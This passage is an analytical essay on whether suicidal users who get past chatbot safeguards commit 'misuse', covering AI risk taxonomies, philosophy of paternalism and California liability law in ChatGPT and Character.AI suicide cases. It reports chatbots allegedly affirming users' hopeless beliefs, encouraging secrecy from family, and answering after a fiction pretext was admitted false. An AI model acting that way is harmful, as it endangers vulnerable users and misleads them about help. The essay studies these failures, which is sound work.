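Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind say in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that misuse occurs when a user intentionally uses an AI system "to cause harm, against the intent of the developer". They are mainly concerned with disasters that advanced AI might cause, but they intend their categories to apply to harm from AI in general. The definition does not require a victim other than the user, so a person who asks for help with ending their life seems to fit it.

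Shah and colleagues sum up misuse in a diagram as "The user is an adversary", which describes a distressed user poorly. They call their definition similar to an older one of malicious use, which requires an aim to undermine the security of "another individual, organization or collective". The word "another" excludes a suicidal user. The two definitions give the same result in the examples that Shah and colleagues give, such as scam calls and cyberattacks, because the attacker and the victim are different people.

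"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" contrasts misuse with misalignment, in which the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". The paper defines "knowingly" very broadly, to cover any reason for a harmful output that lies in the model or its training and that the designers would not endorse. One of its examples is sycophancy. If ChatGPT affirmed Alice Carrier's conclusion about death because training had rewarded agreement, that reply was misaligned, regardless of what she had written to prompt it.

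In this scheme, a mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause. For example, an AI might hurt someone by joking about death when they are at a funeral but have not mentioned it. The replies that Adam Raine's family complains about are different, because he had told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts.

The definition of a mistake also excludes cases in which the user asked for or intended the harm. Suppose a model gives a suicidal user dangerous information because it failed to connect the request with last week's messages. This is an ordinary failure to use context, but it cannot count as a mistake if the user wanted the harm, and it may not count as misalignment either, which leaves misuse as the only label. Shah and colleagues warn that their categories overlap and do not cover everything, so a case that fits only one of them may still need another description.

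The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes malicious use as cases where "someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm", and malfunctions as cases where systems "fail or operate outside intended parameters". The safety report's sections on malicious use cover crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. It lists misleading advice under malfunctions and discusses companion apps under systemic risks, as a possible threat to people's autonomy. Sewell Setzer's death could fall under malfunctions or systemic risks, but it has little in common with the examples of malicious use.

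The same report summarises a framework from the AI company Cohere, which separates malicious use from "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use". Cohere's examples of harm in ordinary use are discriminatory results and insecure code, so it probably did not have suicide in mind. But the framework sorts cases by whether the user is malicious, and a person can break a company's rules without malice.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe misuse as people using AI "in an unethical manner", most clearly when their motives are malicious. Accidents involve AI systems "behaving in unintended ways". Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, and they add a structural view to examine the incentives that made the harm likely.

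Their example is a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found it had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. OpenAI may have had a better motive, privacy, for not referring suicidal users to the police. But in both cases, an investigator who looked only at the final event would miss an earlier decision about how to respond to a warning.

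A breach of terms of use requires much less than any of these definitions, since the user only has to do something the terms forbid. A 16-year-old who uses ChatGPT for chemistry homework without a parent's permission breaks OpenAI's terms without harming anyone.

### Five elements and four users

These definitions draw on five elements, but no definition requires all five. The table applies these elements to four invented users. The attacker wants help building a weapon. The novelist is telling the truth about researching a book about a suicide. The competent adult has wanted to die for years and is not in a sudden crisis. The 16-year-old has told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and then gives a false purpose for a dangerous request.

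| Element | Attacker | Novelist | Competent adult | Distressed 16-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | Yes | No | Intends to die, but may not see death as a harm | Mixed and changeable |
| A victim other than the user | Yes | No | Not intended, though others will grieve | Not intended, though others will grieve |
| Conflict with the developer's aims | Yes | Only if the answer would be dangerous to anyone who read it | Yes, in asking for help to die | Yes in the request, no in seeking support |
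| Knowledge | Knows the rule and the harm | May know the rule | Knows both | Knows the rule after a refusal, but perhaps not how the replies may affect them |
| Capacity to choose | Usually | Yes | Yes, by assumption | Reduced by age and crisis |

Only the attacker clearly has all five. The competent adult comes next closest, but that case lacks a victim who has not agreed to the harm. The adult's family will certainly suffer and could be called victims, but a suicidal person seldom aims to make them suffer, and often dreads it. Adam wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong.

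The developer's aims are hard to apply because a developer has more than one. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to withhold dangerous information and to support people who mention suicide. A distressed teenager's request for dangerous information goes against the first aim, but the teenager is also the kind of person the second aim is meant to help. The same difficulty doesn't arise with people who are building weapons, because no company trains its chatbot to support them.

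### The case for calling it misuse

A user who invents a purpose after a refusal knows the rule and is deceiving the company. Few people would blame a locksmith for opening a door for someone who made up a convincing story about a lost key.

The deception also affects other people. Each time a user gets an answer by lying about their purpose, the developer has more reason to distrust everyone who gives that purpose truthfully. Novelists, nurses and frightened parents may then get worse answers.

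Another argument rests on respect for adults. A depressed adult can still sign a lease, refuse an operation or vote, and it would be insulting to treat everything they write as a symptom. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* criticises media coverage that pathologises chatbot users and reduces a suicide to a single cause. UnHerd (2025) reports a related argument that suppressing online discussions of suicide is paternalistic and may leave people more isolated. If adults are responsible for their own choices, they are also responsible for lying to get past a safeguard.

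A chatbot cannot share the blame either. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) concludes that such systems "should not be regarded as bearers of moral judgment or responsibility". On this view, only the user could make choices in the conversation.

The argument that this is misuse is convincing when an adult hides their distress from the start and defeats a well-designed safeguard, because the company then had no sign of danger. It becomes weaker with every disclosure, since the company cannot rely on a user's cover story once the user has revealed the danger. Although the chatbot itself chose nothing, people chose how to train it, when to release it and what should happen when its software detected a crisis.

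The argument from respect is also hard to reconcile with the word "misuse". If a competent adult has the right to make this choice, the only wrong they have done the company is to lie to it. That is a reason to hold them responsible for the lie, but not to put them in the same category as someone planning an attack.

### The case against

A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm protects the person who might break it, unlike a rule against breaking into a bank's computers, which protects the bank. Some nursing homes similarly lock the front door because they expect that some residents with dementia will try to wander off. If a resident slips out, the staff do not treat them as an intruder, even if they waited until nobody was looking.

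A helper's duty also grows with the signs of danger. A teacher who hears one bleak joke from a pupil may reasonably let it pass. After a month of such jokes and an essay about wanting to disappear, the teacher has to do something, even if the pupil says the essay is fiction. Chatbots may receive more of these signs than teachers do. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research showing that people sometimes tell chatbots very private things because they fear embarrassment and judgment less. The company that runs the chatbot may hold the only record that some users are in danger.

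*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), by Voinea, Register and colleagues, gives the fullest philosophical argument of this kind. It compares chatbots with novels and video games, and treats a conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe that the user helps to write. This might seem to reduce the company's responsibility, since the company, unlike a novelist, does not control every word.

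They reach the opposite conclusion because they base responsibility on whether someone could reasonably foresee a harm and take steps to prevent it. Once Goethe had published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which people blamed for several suicides, he could not see how each reader was reacting or change their copy. Game developers have more control. Riot Games monitors players of *League of Legends* for abusive behaviour and intervenes automatically. Chatbot companies can monitor individual conversations as they happen and update the model for everyone. They can also foresee that some users will be suicidal, even though they cannot predict what a particular user will write.

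Voinea and colleagues add that companies design chatbots so that the fiction carries over into real life. A chatbot may remember past conversations, flatter the user and say it missed them, in an app that looks like the one they use to message friends. If a company profits from features that predictably make it harder to keep fiction and reality apart, the resulting risks "cannot be written off as mere user error or bad luck".

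Tying responsibility to monitoring could reward a company for not monitoring. The philosophers avoid this by also holding a company responsible for risks it could have anticipated without reading anyone's chats. Their account of fiction fits Sewell, who was role-playing with a character, better than Adam, who was talking to ChatGPT as itself. But their argument about foresight and control does not depend on fiction, so it applies to both. It shows that a company can be responsible even when the user did much to steer the conversation, but it does not settle how much responsibility the user also has.

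General ethical principles do not settle whether self-directed harm by a distressed user is misuse. Medical ethicists often rely on four: respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and acting justly. Tech Policy Press' *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots* argues that this framework could not have prevented Sewell's death, and that somebody still has to decide whose risks matter and who bears responsibility. Here, respecting autonomy seems to favour granting the user's request, while avoiding harm favours refusing it. One way to reduce the conflict is to ask how far the request expresses a free choice.

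### Mill and Feinberg on voluntary choice

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". But he thought a passer-by may hold back someone about to take an unsafe crossing if there is no time to warn them, because the person does not want to have an accident. If the person knows the danger, the passer-by should only warn them. Mill made exceptions for children, for people who are delirious, and for anyone in a state "incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". A 16-year-old in crisis may qualify both as a child and as someone in such a state.

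Mill also considered people who advise others to harm themselves. He thought that if people are free to do something, others should generally be free to advise them to do it. He was less sure when the adviser makes a living from promoting what society considers an evil. The comparison with chatbot companies is imperfect because their business is not promoting suicide. But a company that gains from longer conversations has a stake in them that a disinterested friend does not, so even a strong defender of liberty could hold it to a stricter standard.

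The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's exceptions into a theory in *Harm to Self* (1986). He rejects hard paternalism, which overrides someone's voluntary choice for their own good. Soft paternalism allows others to stop someone from harming themselves when the choice is substantially involuntary, or to step in long enough to find out whether it is.

In Feinberg's account, a fully voluntary choice comes from a competent person who is free from coercion, manipulation and false beliefs. The person must also not be exhausted, drunk, under severe time pressure or in the grip of a powerful mood such as depression. Hardly any real choice meets every condition, so he asks whether a choice is voluntary enough for what is at stake. The more serious and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. A tired person's decision to stay up and watch another film can be voluntary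 enough, but their decision to end their life is not.

Two of these conditions concern the chatbot as well as the user. If ChatGPT persuaded Adam that it was wise not to confide in his mother, it may have given him a false belief about the help available to him. A company that appeals to a user's free choice therefore has to consider whether its product made that choice less free.

Getting past a safeguard does not prove that a user's choice to die was voluntary. It shows that they could work out how to get something, and people can do that even when they have little control over wanting it. Compulsive gamblers, for example, can lie skilfully to borrow money. A suicidal person may lie to a chatbot because part of them wants to die, while another part hopes that somebody will see through the lie.

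A well-known weakness of soft paternalism is that it becomes hard paternalism if wanting to die is itself taken as proof that a person is not choosing freely, because no adult who wants to die could then show that the choice is voluntary. Feinberg allows others to initially presume that such a choice is involuntary, but the person must have a chance to show otherwise. Laws that permit assisted dying usually provide that chance by requiring repeated requests and assessments by more than one doctor. A chatbot cannot do anything comparable because it has only text and may have to answer within seconds.

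A chatbot should therefore refuse to help even a competent adult with suicide, without claiming to know that they are incompetent. This limits the adult's liberty less than it might seem. Mill and Feinberg were mainly worried about force, and an adult whose chatbot declines to help remains as free as before, which would not be true if the company sent the police.

### A breach and a failure in one conversation

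Marta, an invented 34-year-old user, tells a chatbot on Monday that she is thinking about suicide, and it responds well. On Thursday she asks for information about a method, and the chatbot refuses. She says the information is for a short story, and it answers. An hour later she admits there is no story, and the chatbot keeps answering.

Marta broke the terms of use and lied. The chatbot failed when it accepted her explanation despite what she had said on Monday, and failed more seriously when it continued after she had told the truth. Her lie helps explain the first harmful answer but not those after her admission, a difference that a single label for the whole conversation would hide.

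Shah and colleagues expect many real events to combine several kinds of risk, and they recommend using the remedies for each. OpenAI and a family could therefore both be right if OpenAI says that a user got around a safeguard and the family says that the safeguard was bad.

Both sides can have done something wrong without sharing the blame equally. Whether Marta was honest and whether the company took enough care are separate questions, and the answer to one does not cancel the other. Her lie counts for less in the company's favour because of what she said on Monday, and because the company knew that people in crisis sometimes hide what they want.

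A company can be at fault for Marta's conversation without having wanted her to come to harm. Some people may resist the position that such harm is not misuse because they think it must then be an accident, and so nobody's fault. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant places negligent but unintended harm between the two. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, comments that "accident" often implies blame when the subject is a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

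This middle position works best if "misuse" keeps its narrower meaning. A company can record that Marta evaded a safeguard without implying that she was its adversary. The 16-year-old in the table also disclosed the danger first, and calling that whole conversation misuse would be wrong even if the teenager broke several terms of use.

### How the label changes incident records

Researchers and regulators use databases of AI incidents to see which harms are common. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025) covers Adam's death. Software classified the incident using categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and placed it under "Overreliance and unsafe use", a subcategory of human-computer interaction, rather than under "Malicious actors & misuse". It recorded the AI as the main cause and the intent as "Unintentional".

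"Unsafe use" still describes something the user did, but without suggesting malice. The entry on intent is less clear because it records whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal, but not whose goal. If an editor changed the main cause from the AI to Adam, the same death could be reclassified as intentional, even though the conversation hadn't changed.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also monitors AI incidents in the news, and AI writes its explanations of why each one qualifies. They vary from case to case:

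- The OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths Through Harmful Reinforcement* (2025) describes ChatGPT's behaviour before a teenager's death as "a malfunction or misuse".
- The OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) attributes Adam's death partly to a "malfunction or design failure".
- The OECD's *Canadian Mother Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Role in Daughter's Suicide* (2026) refers to "a failure or malfunction in the AI's safety mechanisms".

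None of this is good evidence about who was at fault. The software works from news reports, many of which repeat a family's allegations. The Canadian entry even places the incident in San Francisco, although Alice Carrier lived in Montreal. But people who count incidents may rely on these labels, and an entry that says "malfunction or misuse" could be counted as either.

Counting suicides as misuse would also make misuse figures harder to interpret. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analyses 499 publicly reported incidents and finds that malicious use was a common cause and that most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. A reader who sees a rise in misuse will probably think of fraudsters and fake images, and look for ways to stop them. If part of the rise comes from people in crisis, those measures will not help them.

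*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) argues that classifications do little for prevention if they leave out causes and who is responsible. For deaths like these, a record could list separately who was harmed, whether the user disclosed any danger, whether they evaded a safeguard, and how the model replied before and after. OpenAI and the Raine family could agree on some of those entries while disagreeing about the word "misuse".

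### How the label changes the repairs

Shah and colleagues group risks by the remedy each one needs, so the choice of label affects what a developer does next. The table applies their categories to a chatbot that has given harmful replies to a suicidal user.

| Diagnosis | Likely repair | Effect on a distressed user |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Firmer refusals, monitoring, restrictions on people who often trigger alarms | Withholds dangerous information, but may shut out the people who disclose most |
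| Misalignment | Better oversight and changes to what training rewards | Could reduce replies that agree with hopeless beliefs or encourage secrecy |
| Mistake | More testing, better use of context, gradual release | Helps when the model missed an earlier disclosure |
| Structural problem | New incentives, institutions or rules | Could change which models companies release, but slowly |

Restricting access makes sense for attackers, because the system should be difficult and unappealing for them to use. Restricting a suicidal person's access might cut off a conversation they depend on without replacing it. Firmer refusals are useful whether or not self-directed harm counts as misuse, but they would not have changed ChatGPT's reply when Adam wanted to leave a sign for someone to find, because he was not asking for anything a refusal would have withheld.

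Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a more obedient system is also more useful to someone with bad goals. They are writing about future systems far more capable than GPT-4o, but a chatbot that follows instructions more faithfully could cause a similar problem on a small scale. With a suicidal user, it would also have to decide which of two conflicting wishes to follow.

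Blaming the user can also lead to remedies that the user has to carry out. Harcourt (2025), in *Expert Comment*, argues that people need to learn to see chatbots as tools rather than new members of the human community. This could help someone who believes that a character loves them. It would do less for the users quoted by Voinea and colleagues, who know that their chatbot is not a person and are deeply affected by it anyway. Voinea and colleagues also recommend reminders that the chatbot is fictional, but alongside limits on memory and personalisation, extra protection for minors, and outside audits. If serious harm continues despite these measures, they think a company may have to withdraw the product.

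Whether the harm is classed as misuse also affects how a company tests its safeguards. To test for misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may work much harder than the testers. That is sensible for weapons, but testing how the chatbot would treat Marta takes no special skill. A tester would mention suicide on Monday, come back on Thursday with an ordinary excuse, and check whether the chatbot still took Monday's message into account.

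## How courts treat the misuse defence

A court considers misuse and other defences based on the user's conduct late in a case. A family suing over a chatbot must first show that product liability law applies or that the company owed the user a duty of care. It must then prove that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this caused the death. Throughout the case, whether the user broke a rule matters less than whether the company should have expected it. Lawyers use the term "foreseeable misuse" for improper use that a maker should expect and design for.

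Marta's hypothetical conversation shows how this works when a user evades a safeguard. She mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday. On Thursday she got past a refusal by claiming to be writing a story, then admitted there was no story. Suppose she died by suicide that night and her husband sued the company in California.

### Product or service

In California, a company that sells a defective product is strictly liable for the injuries the product causes, so the injured person does not have to prove negligence. A company that provides a service is generally liable only if it was negligent. Families usually plead both strict liability and negligence. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* alleges design defect and failure to warn under both theories. If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service, they lose the strict liability claims but keep the negligence claims.

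Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). But rulings on social media conflict, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains. In 2023 a California court dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta because Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product". The same year, a federal court in California considered each disputed function separately rather than classify whole platforms.

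The function-by-function approach would help Marta's husband. He could sue over a part of ChatGPT that works like an ordinary product feature, such as a classifier that did not connect Thursday's request with Monday's disclosure, and leave aside what ChatGPT is in general. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes courts moving toward asking whether an alleged defect resembles the design choices that product law already judges. Its examples include warnings, safeguards and foreseeable misuse.

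Calling ChatGPT a service also creates a risk for OpenAI, because people who provide skilled services can owe professional duties. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* reports that the insurer Nippon Life, in a suit filed in March 2026, treats OpenAI as a provider of legal services and points out that ChatGPT could pass the bar exam. A family might similarly argue that a company whose chatbot acts as a counsellor should meet a counsellor's standards.

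### What the Garcia order decided

The best-known ruling on these questions is the May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over Sewell Setzer's death. In deciding whether to dismiss the suit before either side had presented evidence, Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Megan Garcia's product liability claims, because those claims concerned specific design features. Under that ruling, it would be harder to bring product liability claims about the ideas a character expresses.

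Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output because users have a right to receive speech. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the output was speech. A judge with more evidence about how the model produces its words could still hold that it is.

If the chatbot's output is speech, an older California case, *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), becomes more important. The parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide sued over recorded music he had been listening to. The state's Court of Appeal ruled against them, partly because the First Amendment protected the music and partly because the record company could not reasonably have foreseen his death. Unlike a recording, which is the same for every listener, Marta's chatbot wrote its answers after she had described her state of mind.

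Conway also refused to dismiss the claims against Character.AI's two founders and Google. Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, says the complaint sufficiently alleged that Google gave significant assistance and had actual knowledge of the product's harms.

The order is one trial judge's early ruling in a case brought under Florida law, so other courts can find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. In July 2025 the court declined to send the disputed questions to an appeals court early, and the settlement in 2026 ended any chance of a later appeal. The order did not decide whether anything Sewell did, such as editing a character's replies, counted as misuse.

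The case still had practical effects. According to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026), the lawyer Meetali Jain told the parents of another user who died that a lawsuit could make OpenAI change course, although publicity had not. Her precedent was the changes Character.AI made after Garcia sued.

#### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from many claims over material that someone else provided. It fits a forum hosting a user's post better than it fits a chatbot, because the chatbot company's own model writes the replies. Marta supplied the false purpose, and the model wrote the dangerous answer. The company would have a stronger argument if a user had dictated the harmful words or written them into a character definition. Even then, plaintiffs can try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a design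 feature, as they increasingly do against social media companies.

### Whether the company owed a duty

Negligence claims require a duty of care, and *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) helps OpenAI on this point. Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old who had been receiving counselling from his church's pastors, died by suicide in 1979. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to make such referrals, even if they can foresee a suicide. Earlier cases had imposed a duty to prevent suicide on hospitals and doctors, who had far more control over a patient's care. The court also worried that liability would discourage people from offering informal counselling.

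Like the pastors in Nally, a chatbot has no licence and cannot admit anyone to hospital, and many people confide in it because it is informal. A company could also argue that a broad duty would lead it to shut out anyone who mentions suicide, which could leave them worse off.

But Nally's parents complained mainly about a failure to help, whereas Marta's husband would be complaining about an answer the chatbot gave. California courts are generally more willing to find a duty when a defendant's own conduct increases a danger, so his claim over the dangerous information would be stronger than a claim that the company should have called someone. *Nally* is also a poor fit for a character that presents itself as a licensed therapist, like the one Sewell used.

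Marta's lie affects what the company could foresee. If she had never mentioned suicide, the company could argue that it had no reason to treat her differently from a novelist. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI makes a similar argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned. Marta's disclosure on Monday makes that argument difficult, and her admission on Thursday makes it harder.

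Some families also rely on negligence per se, which lets a court presume carelessness from the breach of a law meant to prevent that kind of harm. Four of the first eight cases in the California proceeding include this claim, according to the plaintiffs' motion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The motion cites the state law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Intent is hard to prove against a company whose written rules forbid such conduct.

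### Design defect and failure to warn

California has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect "when used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way". The family's own case therefore has to address misuse before the company raises it as a defence. An ordinary user might not expect a chatbot to recognise every invented story, but would probably expect it to stop once the user admits the story is false.

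Courts may decide that language models are too complicated to judge by ordinary expectations and use the risk-benefit test instead. Marta's husband would have to show that the design helped cause her death. The company would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury would weigh how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and that design's cost and drawbacks. The company could argue that a safer design would make it refuse requests from novelists. Marta's husband could answer that a system that retained Monday's conversation would inconvenience very few of them.

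The safer design may be hard to identify. National Law Review notes that no specific piece of programming produces a given reply, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words. This is a problem for claims about how a company trained its model, but less of one for claims about a crisis notice, an age check or a rule for blocking replies, which engineers can add, remove and test like other software.

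Later improvements are useful evidence of what was feasible. California generally bars plaintiffs from using a defendant's later repairs to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict product liability cases. If ChatGPT is a product, jurors could hear about the safety summaries OpenAI added in 2026 as evidence that an earlier version should have had them. OpenAI has a better chance of excluding that evidence if ChatGPT is a service.

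A failure-to-warn claim concerns risks that the company knew or should have known about and that ordinary users would not recognise. Users don't need a warning that suicide is fatal, but Adam Raine's parents may not have known that ChatGPT's safety training could degrade in long conversations, which OpenAI acknowledged publicly only after his death. A user who evades a refusal knows that the information is dangerous but may not know how weeks of agreeable replies could affect them, and their parents may be unaware of both risks.

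The risk that a defendant knew about has to be fairly specific. In 2026 the federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after using ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted the case to wait for the California state cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that Seeborg reasoned that a failure to warn depends on the risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI's years of work on self-harm safeguards make it hard for it to deny knowing about that risk.

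### Causation and suicide as a superseding cause

Marta's husband must show that the chatbot's failure was a substantial factor in her death. If she would have died anyway, it was not. The standard is more likely than not, which allows a rough calculation when the evidence is statistical. If a harmful reply multiplies the risk of suicide by R, the chance that the reply made the difference in a particular death is:

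1 − 1/R

This assumes that the reply never prevents a suicide. When R is 2, as in Dana's example, the chance is exactly 50 percent, so the claim narrowly fails. When R is 3, the chance is 67 percent. A federal appeals court used this reasoning under California law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about birth defects, and required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. No study has measured R for harmful chatbot replies, so families will have to rely mostly on transcripts and experts who can interpret them.

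Even if the reply made a difference, the company could argue that the suicide was a superseding cause, a later act so independent that it ends the earlier wrongdoer's responsibility. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), California's leading case, a negligent defendant is not liable if the person understood the nature of suicide and had the power to control the act. The defendant may be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that led to an uncontrollable impulse. Families have a stronger claim when the defendant meant to cause serious distress.

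Marta's story about fiction would help the company on this point because it took planning, which a lawyer could present as evidence of control. Getting past a safeguard does not prove self-control, but *Tate* still requires her husband to prove something close to a loss of control on her part, and a record of calm, articulate messages would make this difficult.

He would do better to argue that suicide was the danger the company had a duty to guard against. A hospital that carelessly leaves a suicidal patient unsupervised cannot usually escape liability by blaming the patient's act. The same reasoning could apply if the company's duty to Marta included responding safely to suicidal thoughts. *Nally* affects causation as well as duty, because without such a duty he would be left with *Tate*.

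#### The suits against Amazon

In a similar dispute in Washington State, families sued Amazon for selling a product that their relatives had used to end their lives. The families say Amazon kept selling it after learning of earlier deaths. Amazon argues that the product was not defective and that the buyers' deliberate acts caused the deaths. In 2023 a federal judge in Seattle dismissed one suit, *McCarthy v. Amazon*, partly because the buyers already knew of the danger and would have learned nothing new from a further warning. A related case, *Scott v. Amazon*, went to the Washington Supreme Court over whether the buyers' suicides relieved the seller of liability.

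Both Amazon and OpenAI say that the person who died used something lawful in a forbidden or unintended way. Amazon, however, sold the same item to every buyer and usually had no conversation with them. ChatGPT can receive weeks of disclosures from a user before it answers, which makes that user's death easier to foresee. But Amazon supplied a physical means of suicide, while a chatbot often contributes encouragement or information, whose effect is harder to prove. Washington's rulings interpret that state's product liability statute, so a California judge could consider them but would not have to follow them.

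### California's test for misuse

CACI 1245, a standard California jury instruction, sets out the test for a complete misuse defence. The company must prove that, after the product left its possession, someone misused it in a way "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable". The jury must also conclude that the misuse should count as the sole cause of the harm.

Of the five kinds of use that OpenAI listed in its answer to the Raines, only "unforeseeable use" comes close to meeting this test. Use can be unauthorised, unintended and improper without being extraordinary. The defence is also difficult because the rest of OpenAI's own case shows that it plainly foresaw such use. The company bans self-harm in its terms, trains its model to refuse such requests and reports how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

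OpenAI could reply that it foresaw suicidal users but not the way a particular one got past its safeguards. That argument might work for an elaborate jailbreak but not for Marta's ordinary excuse, since OpenAI had discussed reframed requests in its *Model Spec*. The defence is even weaker if the user hid nothing. The San Francisco Focal reports that, according to the Habib family's suit, Mathias asked ChatGPT directly whether he should kill himself.

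The phrase about possession also fits chatbots badly. A ladder manufacturer cannot see who climbs its ladder after it leaves the factory, but ChatGPT runs on computers under OpenAI's control, and the company can block a reply at the moment of the alleged misuse. OpenAI might cite this control to argue that ChatGPT is a service, but the control also weakens the claim that the user alone caused the harm.

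### Comparative fault

Misuse that is foreseeable can still reduce what a family receives. Under comparative fault, a California jury divides responsibility by percentage, and the person who died counts. The state's Supreme Court adopted this rule for negligence in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975) and extended it to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). If a jury put the loss to Marta's husband at $2 million, the possible results would include:

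| The jury's finding | Award |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's failure was not a substantial factor | $0 |
| Marta's misuse was extraordinary, unforeseeable and the sole cause | $0 |
| The company was 70 percent at fault and Marta 30 percent | $1.4 million |
| The company was entirely at fault | $2 million |

OpenAI's argument about evasion is probably most useful in the third row, because there the company doesn't have to show that the evasion was surprising. A jury could blame Marta for the lie and still hold the company responsible for ignoring her disclosure. Two juries could reasonably assign quite different percentages of fault.

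Marta's husband could object to any reduction in damages. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to reduce a hospital patient's damages because of the self-destructive act that her carers had a duty to prevent. A reduction would have let the patient's illness excuse the people responsible for protecting her from it. A California court does not have to follow that decision, and a chatbot company has much less control over a user than a hospital has over a patient. The reasoning is most convincing for the part of the conversation after Marta admitted the truth.

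California juries judge a child's carelessness by what a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience would have done. Adam's workarounds would therefore count less against him than the same messages would against a healthy adult.

A jury can also assign fault to other people, including some who are not part of the lawsuit. For losses such as grief and lost companionship, California makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. OpenAI's claim that people ignored Adam's appeals could therefore reduce an award, but only if those people failed in a legal duty. A friend who misses a hint usually has not failed in one, but parents owe their children reasonable care, so this part of the defence could lead to a painful trial over what a family noticed.

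### Terms of use and minors

OpenAI could use its terms as a contract that limits its liability or as evidence that the user knew the rules. The contract is easier to undo when the user is a child, because California lets minors cancel most contracts before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If a minor dies during that period, the minor's heirs or personal representative can cancel instead. Adam's parents could therefore try to cancel his agreement with OpenAI, including the clause that put use of the service at his sole risk.

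Even if the contract were cancelled, OpenAI could still tell a jury which of its rules Adam broke and that he knew ChatGPT had refused him. The terms would then serve as a kind of warning, and the jury could consider whether a 16-year-old was likely to have read them.

Marta, who was 34, could not have cancelled the contract because of her age. But its terms would not necessarily protect the company from a claim by her husband. California courts generally do not let a seller use a consumer contract to avoid strict liability for physical injuries, and a state statute voids clauses that excuse fraud, wilful injury or breaking the law. A clause limiting liability for ordinary negligence is more likely to be enforced, which gives OpenAI another reason to prefer the label "service".

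### The California proceeding

The coordinated cases, JCCP 5431, may produce the first detailed rulings on these questions. The plaintiffs' lawyers originally asked to combine eight cases, five of them over deaths. According to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of Soelberg's mother, opposed it. The February order covered 12 cases, and by December there were 33.

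By then Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing the proceeding, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central dispute. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", although the proceeding is officially titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. No ruling on that question or trial date appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

The lawyers who requested coordination expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case. One judge can settle shared questions, such as whether product law applies and what OpenAI knew about long conversations, but the misuse defence depends on what each user wrote. Alice Carrier openly rejected crisis lines, while OpenAI says Adam disguised his intentions. A ruling that workarounds are foreseeable would weaken the defence in all the cases, but a jury would still have to read each person's messages to divide the fault.

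### The state lawsuits

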